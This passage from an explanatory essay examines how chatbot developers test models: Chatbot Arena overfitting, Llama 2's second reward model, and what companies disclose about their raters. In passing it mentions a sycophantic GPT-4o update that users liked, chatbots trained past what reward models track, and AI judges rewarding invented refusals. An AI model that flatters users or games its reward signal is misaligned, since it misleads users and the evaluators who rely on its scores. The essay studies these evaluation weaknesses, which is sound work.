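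Arena argued that any sizable lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters. In a second test, the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059. If most of that gap is real, publishing the first version gives voters what they prefer, but we can't tell from the votes alone whether its answers are more accurate.

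The researchers studied the effect of training on Arena data by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of that data in the mix. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as judge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
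| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Arena pointed out, no people judged the answers. AI judges can be badly wrong, as when GPT-4.1 rewarded invented refusals on another version of the same benchmark. The flat MMLU scores also don't prove that the gains were superficial, since practice with real users' requests could improve a model's answers without adding to its factual knowledge.

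About 7% of the prompts that the researchers received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. A developer with recent Arena data can therefore prepare for some of the next month's prompts, even if different people submit them.

### Llama 2's second reward model

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta developed a chatbot over five rounds of RLHF, comparing candidate models mainly by the scores of its own latest reward models. Meta knew that these scores might stop tracking human preferences once the chatbot was trained to maximize them. To detect this, it added a more general reward model, trained on a variety of open-source datasets, and watched for its scores to diverge from those of Meta's own reward models.

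They saw no divergence and suggested that regular updates with new human comparisons might have prevented it. But the second reward model could also have missed a weakness it shared with the first, such as a preference for length.

Llama 2 beat ChatGPT by a smaller margin when GPT-4 was the judge than when Meta's reward models were, though it still won more than 60% of the time. In Meta's human evaluation, the largest Llama 2 won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, or about 52% if ties count as half a win. This is the pattern to expect if part of the gain was specific to the reward models, but the comparison is imperfect because people judged about 4,000 helpfulness prompts and the AI judges used a different, smaller set. Meta also warned that other prompts or instructions could have changed the human results.

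They could also compare each new model with the previous one on new prompts at no extra cost, because annotators judged responses from both in the next round of data collection. The comparison could show when annotators thought a model had become worse, but it didn't provide a held-out panel because the same judgments then served as training data.

### What developers disclose about their raters

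Companies describe their tests in more detail than they describe the people who take part in them. The InstructGPT paper remains unusually clear about which raters contributed to training and which did not.

| System | Source of training judgments | Who checked the result | Separation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Those contractors and a held-out group | By person, within the same vendors |
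| Llama 2, 2023 | Annotators' comparisons | A second reward model, GPT-4 and human evaluators | Different training data for the second reward model |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' thumbs and other reward signals | A small number of users, and in-house experts | Not stated for users |
| Meta AI trained for hearts, 2025 | Users' hearts and expert annotators | Randomly assigned users | By date for the reward model's test set; not stated for users in the live test |
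| Experimental Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | Not stated | Chatbot Arena voters | Not stated |

A company with user accounts could easily fill this gap by reserving a random 1% of accounts, never training on their feedback, and running A/B tests only on them. For ChatGPT in April 2025, that would have been about 5 million people a week. But those users would almost certainly have liked the sycophantic update too. For a product that learns from millions of people, it is more useful to know whether anyone judged it by a different standard from the one used in training, and what happened when the two standards gave different results.

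Disagreements between expert testers and user tests rarely become public. OpenAI explained the April update after hundreds of millions of people had access to it, but a company has little reason to describe an update that its testers stopped, or one they objected to that proved harmless. The public cases therefore aren't enough to estimate how often user tests approve a bad model or how often expert testers raise false alarms. A company would need to know the false alarm rate before letting a few uneasy experts overrule a successful A/B test.
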